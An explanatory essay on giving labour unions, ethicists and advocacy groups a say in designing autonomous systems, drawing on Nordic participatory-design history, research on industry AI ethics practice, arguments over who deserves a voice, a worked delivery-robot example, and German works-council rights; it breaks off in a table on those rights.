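# Giving labour unions, ethicists and advocacy groups a say in the design of autonomous systems, and whether the systems turn out better for society

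## What is being asked, and how an outside group can change a design

An autonomous system is a machine or program that makes or prepares decisions without a person directing each step, such as a delivery robot or software that assigns shifts or scores welfare applications. Companies that build or buy these systems usually decide by themselves what the systems must do. The companies answer mainly to customers and owners, and many of the people who live or work alongside the systems are neither. Labour unions have asked for a say in such decisions since the 1970s, and ethicists and advocacy groups now ask for one too. They argue that the systems would then serve workers and the public better, which is largely an empirical question.

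An example from a railway workshop shows the kind of choice at stake. In 1974 the Swedish State Railways told the union at its locomotive repair shop in Örebro that it would be introducing a computer-based planning system, ISA-KLAR. Project groups interviewed the repairers and split each job into small steps. The computer then listed the steps in order, with timings and tools: fetch two tools, go to the carriage, crawl into position, remove the cotter pin. The union had recently got rid of piecework, and management hoped to use ISA-KLAR to redesign the workplace and direct employees automatically. The railway, as the buyer, stood to gain control over the order and pace of work at the expense of the repairers, who would no longer plan their own jobs, a good part of their skill. This account comes from *Scandinavian Design* by Ehn, who was a member of the research project that later helped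 the union. ISA-KLAR was an early example of what is now called algorithmic management, which is software that assigns, times, monitors or rates people's work.

### The basic terms

A requirement is a condition, stated before or during design, that the finished system must meet. "The program shall time every step of a repair" is a requirement. So is the ban on measuring individuals' work that the Örebro union later demanded.

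A socially motivated system is one whose requirements somebody set partly for the good of people other than its maker and buyer. The phrase refers to the motives of whoever set the requirements and implies nothing about motives inside the machine. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, a position paper by philosophers and engineers, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) write that a person can behave well from a motive of their own, but an artificial agent's motivation to behave ethically comes from its designers, its users, and the regulators who keep order in society. All of these need some way to verify that the machine behaves as they intended.

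If Charisi and colleagues are right, only designers, users and regulators can influence an autonomous system directly. A pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot is none of these, nor is a disabled people's organisation, and a union at best speaks for some of the users. To change a design, advocacy groups and unions would have to persuade or press the designers, organise the users, or win a rule from a regulator.

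Unions bargain for their members, often across many workplaces. The employees of a single workplace elect a works council, which has legal rights to information, consultation and co-decision. An ethics board is a panel of outside experts whom a company or government appoints to advise on the ethics of its products or rules. An advocacy group speaks for a cause, or for people whom a system affects, without being elected to represent them at work. How much say a group has is easier to describe than whether it deserves one, which is a moral question.

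### Degrees of voice

Voice is any recognised way for a group to influence a design decision. The usual measure of it comes from American city planning, in Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969). Arnstein had advised the federal Model Cities programme, where officials called almost any meeting with residents "participation". Her ladder has eight rungs. On the bottom two (manipulation and therapy), officials set out to educate or "cure" the residents. She grouped the next three (informing, consultation and placation) as tokenism, in which residents may listen, speak and even take a few seats on a board, but officials keep the right to decide. Residents hold power of their own only on the top three rungs (partnership, delegated power and citizen control).

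For decisions about a design, four degrees are enough.

| Degree of voice | What the decision-maker must do | Nearest rungs on Arnstein's ladder | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Tell the group what is coming | Informing | AT&T's technology committees with the American telephone unions, from 1980 |
| Consultation | Listen, then decide freely | Consultation, placation | Joint committees of employers and unions in Denmark |
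| Co-decision | Win the group's agreement | Partnership | Matters under codetermination, the German legal term for co-decision |
| Veto | Stop if the group objects | Delegated power | Norwegian workers' right, from 1977, to halt production that endangers their health |

Co-decision and a veto both let an outside group block a proposal, but co-decision also requires the two sides to find something they both accept. An ethics board that can only advise belongs in the consultation row, however eminent its members.

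Arnstein measured how much power participants had, which does not determine whether the result is good. In Denver, planners assumed that poor residents "badly needed consumer education" because local shopkeepers overcharged them. The residents pointed out that the same shopkeepers gave credit and were often the only people in the neighbourhood who would cash a welfare cheque. Although the residents were only being consulted, the two sides agreed to drop the education programme and create credit institutions instead. In Providence, black representatives objected that a plan for six small playgrounds put four in the white half of the neighbourhood and two in the black half. An official replied with a long technical account of costs per square foot, and the meeting endorsed the plan. Arnstein herself warned that in real life her ladder of participation might have 150 rungs, and that neither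 residents nor officials form a single bloc.

To judge whether an outside group improved a system, we can check whether the group changed a requirement, whether the system that went into use changed as well, and whether the people affected fared better. A role in the design process, or even a veto, is weak evidence by itself, because a company can accept a new requirement and never build it, or build it and leave people no better off. The third check is much the hardest, because it requires comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the group had said nothing.

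### The Nordic union projects

The idea that workers should help to design the computers they work with took shape in Norway. In 1970 the Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union decided to start its own research. Under the first, conventional plan, two researchers and two union staff members would study company planning systems and draw up demands. Ehn reports that this did not work because the union people could not apply the findings to daily work in the factories. Local unions at four workplaces then chose problems they already had instead, and their members met at least twice a week to study them with the researchers' help.

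The most tangible result was a new kind of contract, the data agreement. One company signed the first in 1974, and the national union and employer federations signed a central agreement in April 1975. Under it, management had to explain planned computer systems to employees' representatives in language non-specialists could follow before putting decisions into effect, and give them access to the documentation. Workers could also elect a "data shop steward", a union representative for technology. According to Howard and Schneider's *Worker Participation in Technological Change*, unions could also bargain over the company's plans and hire outside consultants at the company's expense, and some of these provisions entered Norway's Work Environment Act of 1977.

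Sweden relied more on statute. Its Joint Regulation Act, known as MBL, took effect in January 1977, and Prime Minister Olof Palme called it the greatest reform since universal suffrage. In practice it gave unions something closer to consultation than co-decision. An employer had to negotiate with the local union before any major change in production, but if the talks failed, the employer decided alone. The union's interpretation of a disputed point prevailed only where the two sides had signed a further agreement, and only until negotiations settled the dispute. Ehn records considerable disappointment among union members.

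At Örebro the union already had representatives in management's project groups for ISA-KLAR, but they achieved nothing because who would plan the work was never on the agenda. In March 1976 the union set up an investigating group of fourteen and called in researchers from DEMOS, a project that the Swedish union confederation supported at four workplaces. At first the union wanted the researchers only to check the system's timings. Through discussion, the union and the researchers came to see the loss of skill as the larger threat, and the group finally demanded that ISA-KLAR stop until an agreement regulated its design and use. The national union backed the demand and management accepted it. Repair workers then did the design work themselves in new planning groups. They proposed teams that would plan their own jobs, with every worker able to do every task from dismantling to final assembly.

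This clearly passes the first check, but the evidence on the others is thinner. A 1988 report that Ehn quotes found a real dialogue between union and management at Örebro, though it partly credited a new director whose ideas about efficient organisation happened to overlap with the union's.

By 1981 the researchers had concluded that bargaining over existing technology left too little room for change, so they set out to design their own. The UTOPIA project joined the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union with computer scientists in Stockholm and Aarhus to develop tools for laying out newspaper pages and processing images. Written system descriptions meant little to the printers, and the team made progress when it built mock-ups on which the printers could do their actual work. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall a wooden mouse and a cardboard laser printer. In 1983 the project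 published requirement specifications that set out what workers should demand of new technology, and unions used them in collective bargaining.

Few of the systems spread, and the participants and their critics explain this differently. Ehn's explanation is that the supplier of the system that grew out of UTOPIA ran short of capital and sold the rights to a company interested mainly in image processing. Kraft and Bansler (1992), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, look instead at the pilot site, the Stockholm newspaper Aftonbladet. The newspaper bought the technology, but its management refused to adopt the new organisation of work that the project had planned to go with it, and the journalists' union also opposed the experiment. The supplier's shortage of capital cannot explain this opposition within the newspaper. Because the newspaper adopted the tools without the arrangement that was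 supposed to make room for the printers' skills, UTOPIA passes the first check and perhaps half of the second.

Kraft and Bansler found the same weakness across the region. Local unions lacked the time and knowledge to develop rival designs. National federations valued their close relations with employers and cut funding once they saw that the projects challenged those relations. Above all, the unions had little or no authority to block anything. The Danish agreement, for example, required employers only to give notice of a change and hear the reaction. Howard and Schneider describe another obstacle, which has grown since. Companies were increasingly buying ready-made packages, often from the United States, that Norwegian unions had no part in designing.

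The historian Lundin (2011) adds in *Designing Democracy* that UTOPIA depended on public research money, a state-owned supplier and sympathetic newspapers, and would probably not have happened without them. He also provides the closest thing to evidence on the third check, an observer's 1990 remark that graphic workers had kept their occupations to a considerably greater extent in Sweden than in the English-speaking countries. That is suggestive, but Swedish unions and labour law differed from British and American ones in so many ways that little of this can be credited to UTOPIA.

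The method did spread. Participatory design, in which the people who will use a system or be affected by it share in designing it, grew out of these projects, and early sessions with users and cheap prototypes became common practice. Bødker and colleagues describe this as a standard to which "most developers pay at least lip service".

### How influence reaches a company's decision

A group without a seat in the company has four main ways to affect what it builds.

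An outside group can bring information that the designers lack. In the late 1970s the Norwegian postal authorities planned to automate the accounts of some 450 post offices. Two union members sat in on the project but ended up answering technical questions, and described themselves as "hostage" to the technology. The union then asked for a separate study. Sixteen postal workers spent fifteen months working out what a good post office job would look like and comparing the specifications with it. They recommended optical character readers in each local office, to avoid monotonous jobs in data-entry centres, and small movable text displays instead of bulky terminals that might come between clerk and customer. These teams had no formal status, and some of their proposals were expensive, yet Howard and Schneider report that they influenced major aspects of the specifications. The teams had union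 support and had become the resident experts on a subject that the design team could not ignore.

A group can also threaten to harm a company's business, most obviously by striking. Ehn traces the Swedish reforms back to a wildcat strike by iron miners in the north. But a strike is an imprecise way to shape a design. Kraft and Bansler point out that strikes in the Nordic countries were illegal while a collective agreement was in force, and a technical project could start and finish in that time. A group can instead put a company's sales and reputation at risk by influencing its customers. TCO, the Swedish confederation of white-collar unions, began to certify computers and display screens, and user organisations helped to make the label a market advantage. By 2000, according to Bødker and colleagues, more than 100 million people had certified equipment, and most of them had no idea that a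 union was behind the label. The label applied to equipment, which buyers can compare before paying. It is harder to see how one would certify a system that changes with every update.

Legal rights are a third route, and their wording matters. In 1980 AT&T and its unions set up Technology Change Committees, where the company would tell the unions about planned changes six months ahead. The unions gained no right to take part in design or testing, and the committees could not make binding decisions. A Harvard Business School study found that nearly two-thirds of the committees never met in the first three years. More than half of the union members who answered a survey said that management regularly failed to give the promised notice, and 75 percent said that discussion had never changed the design of a system or the way the company introduced it. Howard and Schneider also put some of the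 blame on the unions, which had sent busy district officials and committed little training or money. They conclude that formal rights and informal know-how are each weak without the other.

Lastly, an outside group can work through someone inside the company who will argue its case. At AT&T, the engineers who determined how the systems would work rarely sat on the committees. Management sent labour-relations staff, who often knew as little about coming systems as the unionists did. The Norwegian Bank Employees' Union instead built relationships with the technical staff at the banks' research and development centre, until some designers there came to prefer working with the union. One system under discussion was an automated loan processor with built-in lending criteria, and a joint team of managers and workers at a savings bank chain recommended that the individual bank worker keep the power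 to grant or refuse a loan. In today's AI companies, the go-between is often a product manager. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) describes these managers as critical, little-studied actors in the gap between a company's stated principles and its daily practice.

### A worked choice between two designs

A simple rule puts these channels together. Suppose that a company can build design A, which earns more, or design B, which is kinder to some outside group. Let v be the value to the company of the information that the group brings to B, p the chance that the group fights A, and c the cost of that fight to the company. The company picks B when

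profit(B) + v > profit(A) − p·c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that design A earns the company 100 and design B earns 90. A fight over A would cost 30, and the company puts the chance of one at 0.25. If the group brings no useful information, A is worth 100 − 0.25 × 30 = 92.5 and B is worth 90, so the company builds A. If the group knows something that makes B worth 4 more, B is worth 94 and the company builds B. A stronger threat could have changed the choice without any information, because A is worth less than 90 if the chance of a fight is above one in three.

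A legal right enters the sum by striking A off the list altogether, or by making a fight likelier and dearer. An ally inside the company alters what the person deciding believes about v, p and c, which may be far from the truth. Meetings, studies and delay cost money too, and that should come off B's side. The rule is crude, since it treats the company as a single calculator. (Economists who model works councils also weigh the information that employees share against the bargaining power they gain.)

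The formula's most important feature is that it leaves out the harm A does to other people. For example, again with invented figures and v at zero, suppose a well-organised workforce would lose 5 under A and has an even chance of mounting a fight that costs the company 30. A is then worth 85 to the company, so it builds B. If a scattered public would lose 50 but has only a one in twenty chance of organising the same fight, A is worth 98.5, and the company builds A. A group's influence depends on its leverage, and the size of the harm matters only to the extent that it makes a fight more likely or more costly, or moves somebody inside the company.

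In the first case, the company gave up 10 to spare its workers a loss of 5, so the two together ended up 5 worse off. In the second, the company gained 10 while others lost 50. Giving more say to groups that already have leverage therefore does not necessarily make systems better for society, even when it changes the design every time.

Later events in the Nordic countries fit the rule fairly well. Bødker and colleagues write that in the early 1980s managers opposed the changes in work that the unions proposed. By 2000 production had moved in the direction the unions had suggested. Work had become more rewarding, productivity had risen, and top management strongly supported the change, even though the unions had grown weaker. In terms of the inequality, p·c had fallen and profit(B) had risen. This account is based on participants' recollections, not measurements, but it counts against the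 view that only pressure makes a company change.

### What AI companies have done

If the rule is roughly right, developers who approve of ethics but face no pressure will probably do little about it. An early study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), found this pattern in interviews with six people at five companies that developed AI, including a small healthcare firm and a vehicle maker with more than 25,000 employees. All six said ethics was useful to their organisation, but they also said their company's AI development practices did not take it into account.

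Part of the trouble was the word "ethics", which one respondent avoided because everybody understood it differently. The respondents did worry about practical matters, such as whether they could see how their systems worked, and three of the five companies had taken clear steps on that. The respondent in healthcare said strict regulation had already settled many ethical matters there, so developers met the requirements routinely and thought less about ethics.

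The flat "no" of 2019 came from only six interviews and would no longer be a fair summary. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies of practitioners published between 2019 and August 2025. It reports that awareness has grown, the work has become more professional and routine, and companies increasingly adopt toolkits and guidelines. Companies have also begun to engage end users, outside domain experts and the people who label their data, though often with friction. Training and organisational support remain uneven. *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025) cites surveys in which developers report pressure to put performance and innovation ahead of practical work on ethics. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) cites several scholars who warn that a company can publish an ethics statement in place of real accountability.

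Most of this research relies on practitioners' accounts of their own work. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and two ran controlled experiments. About 80 percent included participants from the United States, and nine included any from Asia. Practitioners' accounts can show that a team discussed a requirement, but they can seldom show that the deployed system changed, let alone that anyone outside the company was better off.

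The best recent source on whom companies listen to, and why, is *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), by Kallina, Bohné and Singh. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 public, intergovernmental and civil-society organisations, which recommend involving outsiders partly to shift decision-making power towards affected communities. They also surveyed 130 AI practitioners and interviewed ten. The practitioners' companies involved people mainly for commercial reasons, such as providing value to customers and complying with the law. An earlier study that Kallina and colleagues discuss selected practitioners who favoured public participation, but even these practitioners rarely saw any at their own workplaces, and the barriers they described often stemmed from limited time and money.

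## Who should have a say, and on what grounds

Companies that involve outsiders for commercial reasons will tend to choose people who are useful to them or could cause them trouble, and these may not be the people with the best claim to a say. A group might base its claim on how the system will affect it, on first-hand knowledge of the work or the harm, on skill in moral reasoning, or on a right to speak for people who cannot attend. Unions, ethicists and advocacy groups differ greatly in how strong a claim they have on each of these grounds.

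### Being affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision affects should be able to take part in making it. Medieval lawyers had a similar maxim, "what touches all, all must approve". The principle is appealing in a case like driverless lorries, where only the manufacturer's shareholders have a vote, even though a driver who could lose a livelihood has far more at stake than most of them.

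The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it makes it hard to decide whom to include. Driverless lorries would also affect roadside cafés, other motorists, railway freight workers and anyone who buys goods that travel by road. The list of affected people also depends on the decision itself. If the lorries had to stay on motorways, they would hardly affect city cyclists, but cyclists could argue for that rule only if they were already included in the discussion. The political philosopher Robert Goodin concluded in 2007 that the principle, taken seriously, would include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which means nearly everybody on nearly every question.

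Some theorists take this as a reason to drop the principle for companies. Stehr (2022), in *The Boundary Problem in Workplace Democracy*, accepts the very wide range and argues that it is less of a problem than it seems. One way to make the principle workable is to give people influence in proportion to their stake, so that a lorry driver would have a large say and a shopper a tiny one. Somebody would still have to measure the stakes, and the parties would dispute the measurements.

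A narrower rule, the all-subjected principle, gives a say only to people whom the decision-maker can compel. This favours employees over customers, because a warehouse worker must follow the software's instructions or risk dismissal, while a customer who dislikes an app can delete it. At a University of Oxford (2026) discussion of AI ethics, one speaker called workplace AI a "governmental" technology because it changes how employers divide and assign work, and added that workers expect a say in it. But the rule leaves out pedestrians, whom no company can compel but who still have to use the pavement.

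Unions have a good claim to a say under either principle, since their members are both affected and required to follow orders. Advocacy groups have a claim only through the people they speak for, and ethicists have no claim simply by being ethicists.

### Knowing the work or the harm

First-hand knowledge of the work is a different ground for giving people a say, because it may make the system work better. *AI Failure Loops in devalued work* (Kawakami, 2026) describes AI systems for school teaching, social work and home health care that fell short in use because their makers had an oversimplified idea of the job. Kawakami blames too much confidence in AI combined with too little in the workers' expertise.

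For *Moral and social ramifications of autonomous vehicles* (2022), Dubljević, Douglas and colleagues interviewed nine American drivers about driverless vehicles between December 2019 and March 2020. Four drove lorries and five drove for Uber or Lyft. Earlier researchers had mostly questioned technologists, decision-makers and ethicists, whom the team calls "high-level experts". The team compared the drivers' answers with five claims from one such study, which was based on interviews in 2018 with officials, lawyers, manufacturers, academics and trade union representatives.

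The drivers agreed with the experts that automation would change transport a great deal and that employers should be frank about it. They disagreed with one another about retraining and who should deal with the consequences. But they rejected the experts' suggestion that driving was "unsatisfying and potentially unhealthy" and that losing the jobs could therefore be good if other work was available. All nine regarded their own driving as a net positive.

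They also raised points that someone who had never done the job could easily miss. A driver can step in, or call the police, if one passenger seems to be threatening another. A lorry driver whom the study calls Christina used to go inside the trailer and check the load. Now robots load the trailers, and she finds out at delivery that they have placed a slab wrongly or left something out. Another driver could imagine automated lorries in Texas or Nebraska, but not in the whiteouts of Wyoming. Designers could turn each of these points into a requirement, such as a way for passengers to summon help, an inspection before the lorry leaves, or a rule for stopping in snow.

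Nine volunteers who answered a flyer and received a $60 gift card can show that experts missed something, but not how many drivers would agree. The "net positive" also needs qualifying. An earlier version of the study, *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* by Dubljević, Ajmeri and colleagues (2021), quotes more of what the drivers said. One student called driving for Uber a great college job but "a very, very sad career", and another Uber or Lyft driver could not wait for cars to become fully autonomous. When people who drive to top up their income enjoy the job, that is weak evidence of what driving is like as a living.

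Knowing a job also doesn't mean knowing how fast technology will move. Almost all the drivers thought automation was at least ten years away, but in October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public near Phoenix. Dubljević and colleagues ask for what amounts to consultation, in which policymakers seriously consider what drivers know but drivers do not have the final word.

The 2018 experts included union representatives. The later interviews do not show which of the experts had called driving unsatisfying, but a union official who stopped driving years ago may no longer have the knowledge that justified including them. The Norwegian postal union dealt with this problem by sending current postal workers.

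### Moral expertise

The case for ethicists rests mainly on the idea that some people are better than others at moral reasoning. Peter Singer defended this idea in a short 1972 paper, *Moral Experts*. He argued that someone who understands moral concepts and arguments, and has time to collect the facts and think, should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone who lacks these advantages. Singer was answering an older view, held by C. D. Broad among others, that telling people what to do was not part of a moral philosopher's job.

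Later critics have asked how anyone could identify a moral expert. We can check a weather forecaster's record against the weather, but to check an ethicist's record we would already need to know the right moral answers. Ethicists also disagree with one another, so we cannot use consensus as a substitute. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of philosophers, about 32 percent accepted or leaned towards deontology (which centres on duties), 31 percent towards consequentialism (which judges acts by their results) and 37 percent towards virtue ethics (which centres on character). A company that wants a particular answer can therefore choose an ethicist who is likely to give it.

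Another criticism concerns how ethicists behave. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, a 2014 paper by Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, surveyed American professors and checked some of their answers against actual conduct. It compared ethicists with other philosophers and with professors in other fields on matters such as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and eating meat. Overall, the ethicists behaved no better than the others. Sixty percent of them rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as morally bad, against 19 percent of the professors outside philosophy. Yet 37 percent of the ethicists said they had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, which was not significantly different from the other groups.

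This does not refute Singer, since a doctor who smokes can still give good advice about smoking. Experiments by Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman are more damaging because they tested judgement. The order in which philosophers, including specialists in ethics, read moral dilemmas affected their verdicts about as much as it affected other educated people's.

Ethicists can still be useful, because training in philosophy helps people notice hidden assumptions and conflicts between rules. But even proven expertise would not give them the right to decide. The philosopher David Estlund's reply to such a claim was "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Moral expertise is therefore a reason to let ethicists advise and publish their advice, but not to give them a veto.

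### Speaking for others

Unions have the clearest mandate of the three groups, because members elect the leaders and can remove them. In the United States, a recognised union must also fairly represent everyone in the bargaining unit, including non-members, though non-members usually cannot vote on the contract. Unions do not have to answer to job-seekers, customers or workers at other firms. An agreement that protects current staff by freezing recruitment harms job-seekers, who have no vote in the union. Critics also accuse German works councils of favouring current staff over outsiders.

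National federations often take a broader view. In its response to a 2023 government white paper, the TUC, the federation of British trade unions, called for job applicants and the self-employed, as well as employees, to be protected from harm by AI. It is easier for a federation to include outsiders in a policy document than for a local branch to include them when negotiating over its own members' jobs.

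Advocacy groups can speak for people who have no influence as customers or union members. A pedestrian doesn't buy the delivery robot she meets on the pavement, so its maker loses no sale by annoying her. *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* treats public challenge as a backstop for interests that decision-makers have excluded or never imagined. Protecting those interests may not require a seat in the design process if outsiders can challenge a decision and the company has to respond.

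Many advocacy groups appoint themselves, and foundations or donors often pay for their work. The people they claim to represent may have no way to dismiss them. An organisation whose members elect its leaders therefore has a stronger claim to a say than one that only takes up a group's cause. Even well-meaning groups can neglect the worst-off people they represent. Dara Strolovitch surveyed 286 American advocacy organisations for *Affirmative Advocacy* (2007) and found them much less active on issues affecting disadvantaged subgroups of their constituents than on those affecting more advantaged subgroups.

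Ethicists usually do not represent any group. The members of an ethics board are not accountable to a constituency, but they may depend on the company for their next appointment.

### Leaving it to owners and the law

The economist Milton Friedman would have opposed giving any of these groups a say as a matter of social responsibility. In a 1970 essay in the *New York Times Magazine*, he argued that managers work for a company's owners and should make as much money as they can within the law and ethical custom. In his view, a manager who gives up profit for a social cause in effect taxes the owners and decides how to spend the proceeds. In a democracy, that is the job of elected officials, whom voters can remove. By this argument, owners who want to help couriers or pedestrians can do so with their own dividends. Friedman also doubted that managers knew how to serve the social causes they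 took up.

This objection is strong against an unelected ethics board with power over a company's products, but much weaker against unions. A manager who accepts a union's design to avoid a costly strike is still serving the owners, just as in the inequality between designs A and B. If a parliament gives works councils a right of co-decision, elected officials have set the rule, and a company that follows it is obeying the law, as Friedman wanted.

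Friedman's division of labour also depends on adequate laws that companies do not write for themselves. The TUC complained that the 2023 British white paper made no specific provision for AI in the workplace, and predicted that technology companies would abandon voluntary frameworks once these conflicted with attractive products. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, objects that AI companies raise the alarm about their own technology while asking for more room to regulate themselves. Company law also partly departs from Friedman's view. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, directors must have regard to employees' interests while promoting the company's success for its shareholders. Ahern (2026), in *Directors' duties in the age of agentic artificial intelligence*, asks how boards should treat those interests when AI offers higher profits but displaces staff.

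The philosopher Himmelreich (2022) makes a version of the objection that relies less on ownership. *Against "Democratizing AI"* opposes calls for more people to take a direct part in more decisions about AI. Himmelreich argues that these calls have weak grounds because they do not answer a real demand for legitimacy. We ask who authorised a law because the state can force us to obey it, and most product designs have no such force behind them. Wide participation would also duplicate existing governance and use a lot of resources, which would create new injustices, as when people with spare time gain more influence than people with two jobs. It can also be morally short-sighted. A meeting about driverless taxis might be full of drivers worried about their income, with nobody there for the people whom safer cars would save. Himmelreich considers participation the wrong response to the injustices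 that prompt the calls for it, and would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

*Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) replies that eight common sceptical arguments seem plausible but rest on misconceptions, though it accepts that democratising AI may have drawbacks. Two more specific replies seem to work against Himmelreich. Participation duplicates existing governance only where that governance covers the decision, and regulators seldom review how a scheduling program ranks workers. Employers can also exert force, as the state does, since an employee who ignores the program can lose a job. The objections about cost and short-sightedness are harder to answer, but they are strongest against open meetings on every design and weaker against a union that already has members, elections and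 staff.

### Balancing power

Several American policy organisations have also argued for worker voice on the ground that employers already have too much power. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, published on 30 November 2026, argues that workers need "countervailing power" against employers because the labour market already favoured employers before they deployed AI. It adds that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions enable them to win protection. The institute, a left-leaning think tank close to organised labour, issued the brief with three partners, including the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation.

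The progressive Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy*, from the same month, argues that policymakers who focus on AI are neglecting labour reform. Its author, Patrick Oakford, proposes industry standard boards and sectoral bargaining. In sectoral bargaining, unions negotiate with several employers at once, and the agreement binds every workplace in an industry or region, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Sectoral bargaining FAQ*. Oakford also wants Congress to stop federal labour law from blocking state action on multi-employer bargaining over AI.

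Sectoral bargaining would partly answer the complaint that unions protect only their own members. Hertel-Fernandez (2026), in *Solidarity Insurance for AI*, notes that American workers face AI with union membership at a historic low, with only about one employee in ten belonging to a union. According to the labour-law blog OnLabor, agreements in many countries with sectoral bargaining cover far more workers than the unions have members. France is the extreme case, where about a tenth of employees belong to unions but collective agreements cover nearly all employees. But negotiators are then further removed from the people they bind, because a small membership bargains for almost everyone.

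Unlike the other grounds, the argument from power explains why being consulted may not be enough. But it justifies a counterweight only for people who deal directly with the employer. Stronger unions might resist surveillance that harms their members yet accept a robot that inconveniences the public, particularly if the robot creates union jobs. *Boosting U.S. worker power and voice in the AI-enabled workplace*, from Equitable Growth, another left-leaning think tank, is more hopeful. It argues that bargaining and legal minimum standards push employers to invest in workers' skills and discretion, which also benefits customers and society. That is a prediction about results, and it could hold in one industry but not another.

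Unions and advocacy groups sometimes act together. The AFL-CIO, the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, signed a statement that the Economic Policy Institute published, urging Congress to protect working people. Groups that agree on the need for a law may still want different designs.

### Asking people directly

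If organisations represent people imperfectly, a company or government could ask people directly instead. The strongest proposal is to draw a random sample of citizens, give them time and evidence, and let them decide. The panel's members don't depend on donors or need to win re-election. *Democratising AI* (2023) concludes that such a panel has a stronger claim to democratic legitimacy than a meeting of interest groups alone. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, point to first steps by companies, including Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI, in which about 1,000 Americans helped to write principles for a chatbot.

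Random selection can leave out the people who bear most of the harm when there are few of them. In a city where one adult in a thousand is a courier, a random panel of 100 adults has about a 90 percent chance of containing no couriers. The panel also disbands afterwards, whereas a union will still exist when the company updates the software.

Company programmes raise other doubts. In 2023 OpenAI paid ten teams to design ways for the public to take part in decisions about generative AI. Moats and Ganguly (2024), in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?*, interviewed some of the teams and found that the programme tacitly assumed, among other things, that participation must work at large scale and should produce abstract principles on which people agree. Such a process has no place for local knowledge, such as a courier's knowledge that a particular gate sticks. *Power to the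 People?* (2022) argues that participation run by private companies cannot replace democratic politics, and warns that companies may co-opt the people who take part.

The two methods can work together. *Democratising AI* suggests that interest groups can contribute to a panel's discussions while the representative sample makes the final recommendations. Couriers and disabled residents could then give evidence without either group being able to veto the other. The weakness is that whoever chooses the question can limit what the panel discusses. If it may discuss only a robot's appearance, it will not help the couriers.

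### A delivery robot and four groups

Suppose a grocery chain wants to replace its couriers with robots that travel on the pavement. The robots would deliver at any hour, which would help disabled customers who find shopping difficult, but they would also put couriers out of work and crowd the pavements. Who gets a say in the robots' design will depend on the grounds used for including people.

| Ground for a seat | Who gets one | Who does not |
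|---|---|---|
| Being affected | Disabled customers, couriers, everyone who uses the pavements | An outside ethicist |
| Being under the company's orders | Couriers | Customers, pedestrians |
| First-hand knowledge | Couriers (gates, kerbs and stairs), disabled customers (reaching into the robot), blind people and wheelchair users (getting past it) | An outside ethicist |
| Moral expertise | An ethicist | Everyone else |
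| Speaking for others | The town council, the couriers' union if they have one, a disabled people's organisation with elected leaders | A campaign group that answers only to its donors |
| Ownership within the law | The company | Everyone else, except as voters |

An invented example shows how much the choice of voting rule matters. Because of the robot, 60 disabled customers would each gain 10 units of well-being, 20 couriers would each lose 20, and 5,000 pedestrians would each lose 0.1. If everyone affected has one vote and follows self-interest, the robot loses by 5,020 to 60. If only customers and couriers vote, it wins by 60 to 20. If votes are in proportion to stakes, it loses by 900 to 600, because the couriers' losses total 400 and the pedestrians' total 500.

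Now suppose the groups can negotiate the requirements. The company agrees to keep the robots slow and off the narrowest pavements, which halves the pedestrians' loss to 250, and finds equally good work for ten of the couriers, which halves the couriers' loss to 200. The robot then wins the weighted vote by 600 to 450, though it would still lose heavily if each voter had one vote.

An ethicist could point out that the weighted vote assumes many small annoyances can outweigh one lost livelihood. But two ethicists might disagree about the designs. A consequentialist who adds up gains and losses would reject the first design and accept the second. A follower of T. M. Scanlon, who compares individual complaints one at a time, would reject both, because each of the ten remaining couriers still loses 20 and no customer gains more than 10. Members of the disabled people's organisation may also disagree,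 since they could include both a customer who needs the robot and a wheelchair user who cannot get past it.

The most defensible arrangement would probably divide the decision. Disabled customers should help specify the lid and the height of the shelf, and blind people and wheelchair users should test how the robot behaves when they meet it. The union should bargain over jobs. The council should decide whether robots may use the pavement at all, because the pavement is public and voters can remove the councillors. This would not settle how much say the ten couriers should have. The council could easily outvote them, but a veto for their union could keep the robot from 60 customers who have no vote in the union.

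## German works councils and factory robots

German law divides decisions about workplace technology between employers and works councils. The council must agree to some features of a new system and need only be consulted on others, while the employer decides whether to buy the system. Many plants have no council, so economists can compare how workers with and without one fared when robots arrived, with evidence on a scale that exists for few other forms of participation.

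Any plant with at least five permanent employees can have a works council, but the employees have to initiate it. Findeisen, Dauth and Schlenker (2025) report in *Organized Labor Versus Robots?* that 41 percent of German workers had a council at their plant in 2015. The share ranged from nine percent in plants with between five and 50 employees to 89 percent in plants with more than 500.

### What a council may decide

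A car-parts plant might want to install a welding robot with a camera that records how long each operator takes to load it. The Works Constitution Act, which the Federal Ministry of Justice publishes in English translation, gives the works council different rights over different parts of this plan.

| Part of the plan | The council's right | If the two sides disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the robot | Information and consultation | The employer decides |
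| The camera's record of each operator | Co-decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| New shift times to keep the robot busy | Co-decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Retraining welders whose skills no longer suffice | Co-decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| General rules for choosing whom to transfer or dismiss | Co-decision | A conciliation committee decides |
| Dismissing a particular welder | Consultation, with a right to object on listed grounds | The employer may dismiss, and a labour court decides if the welder sues |

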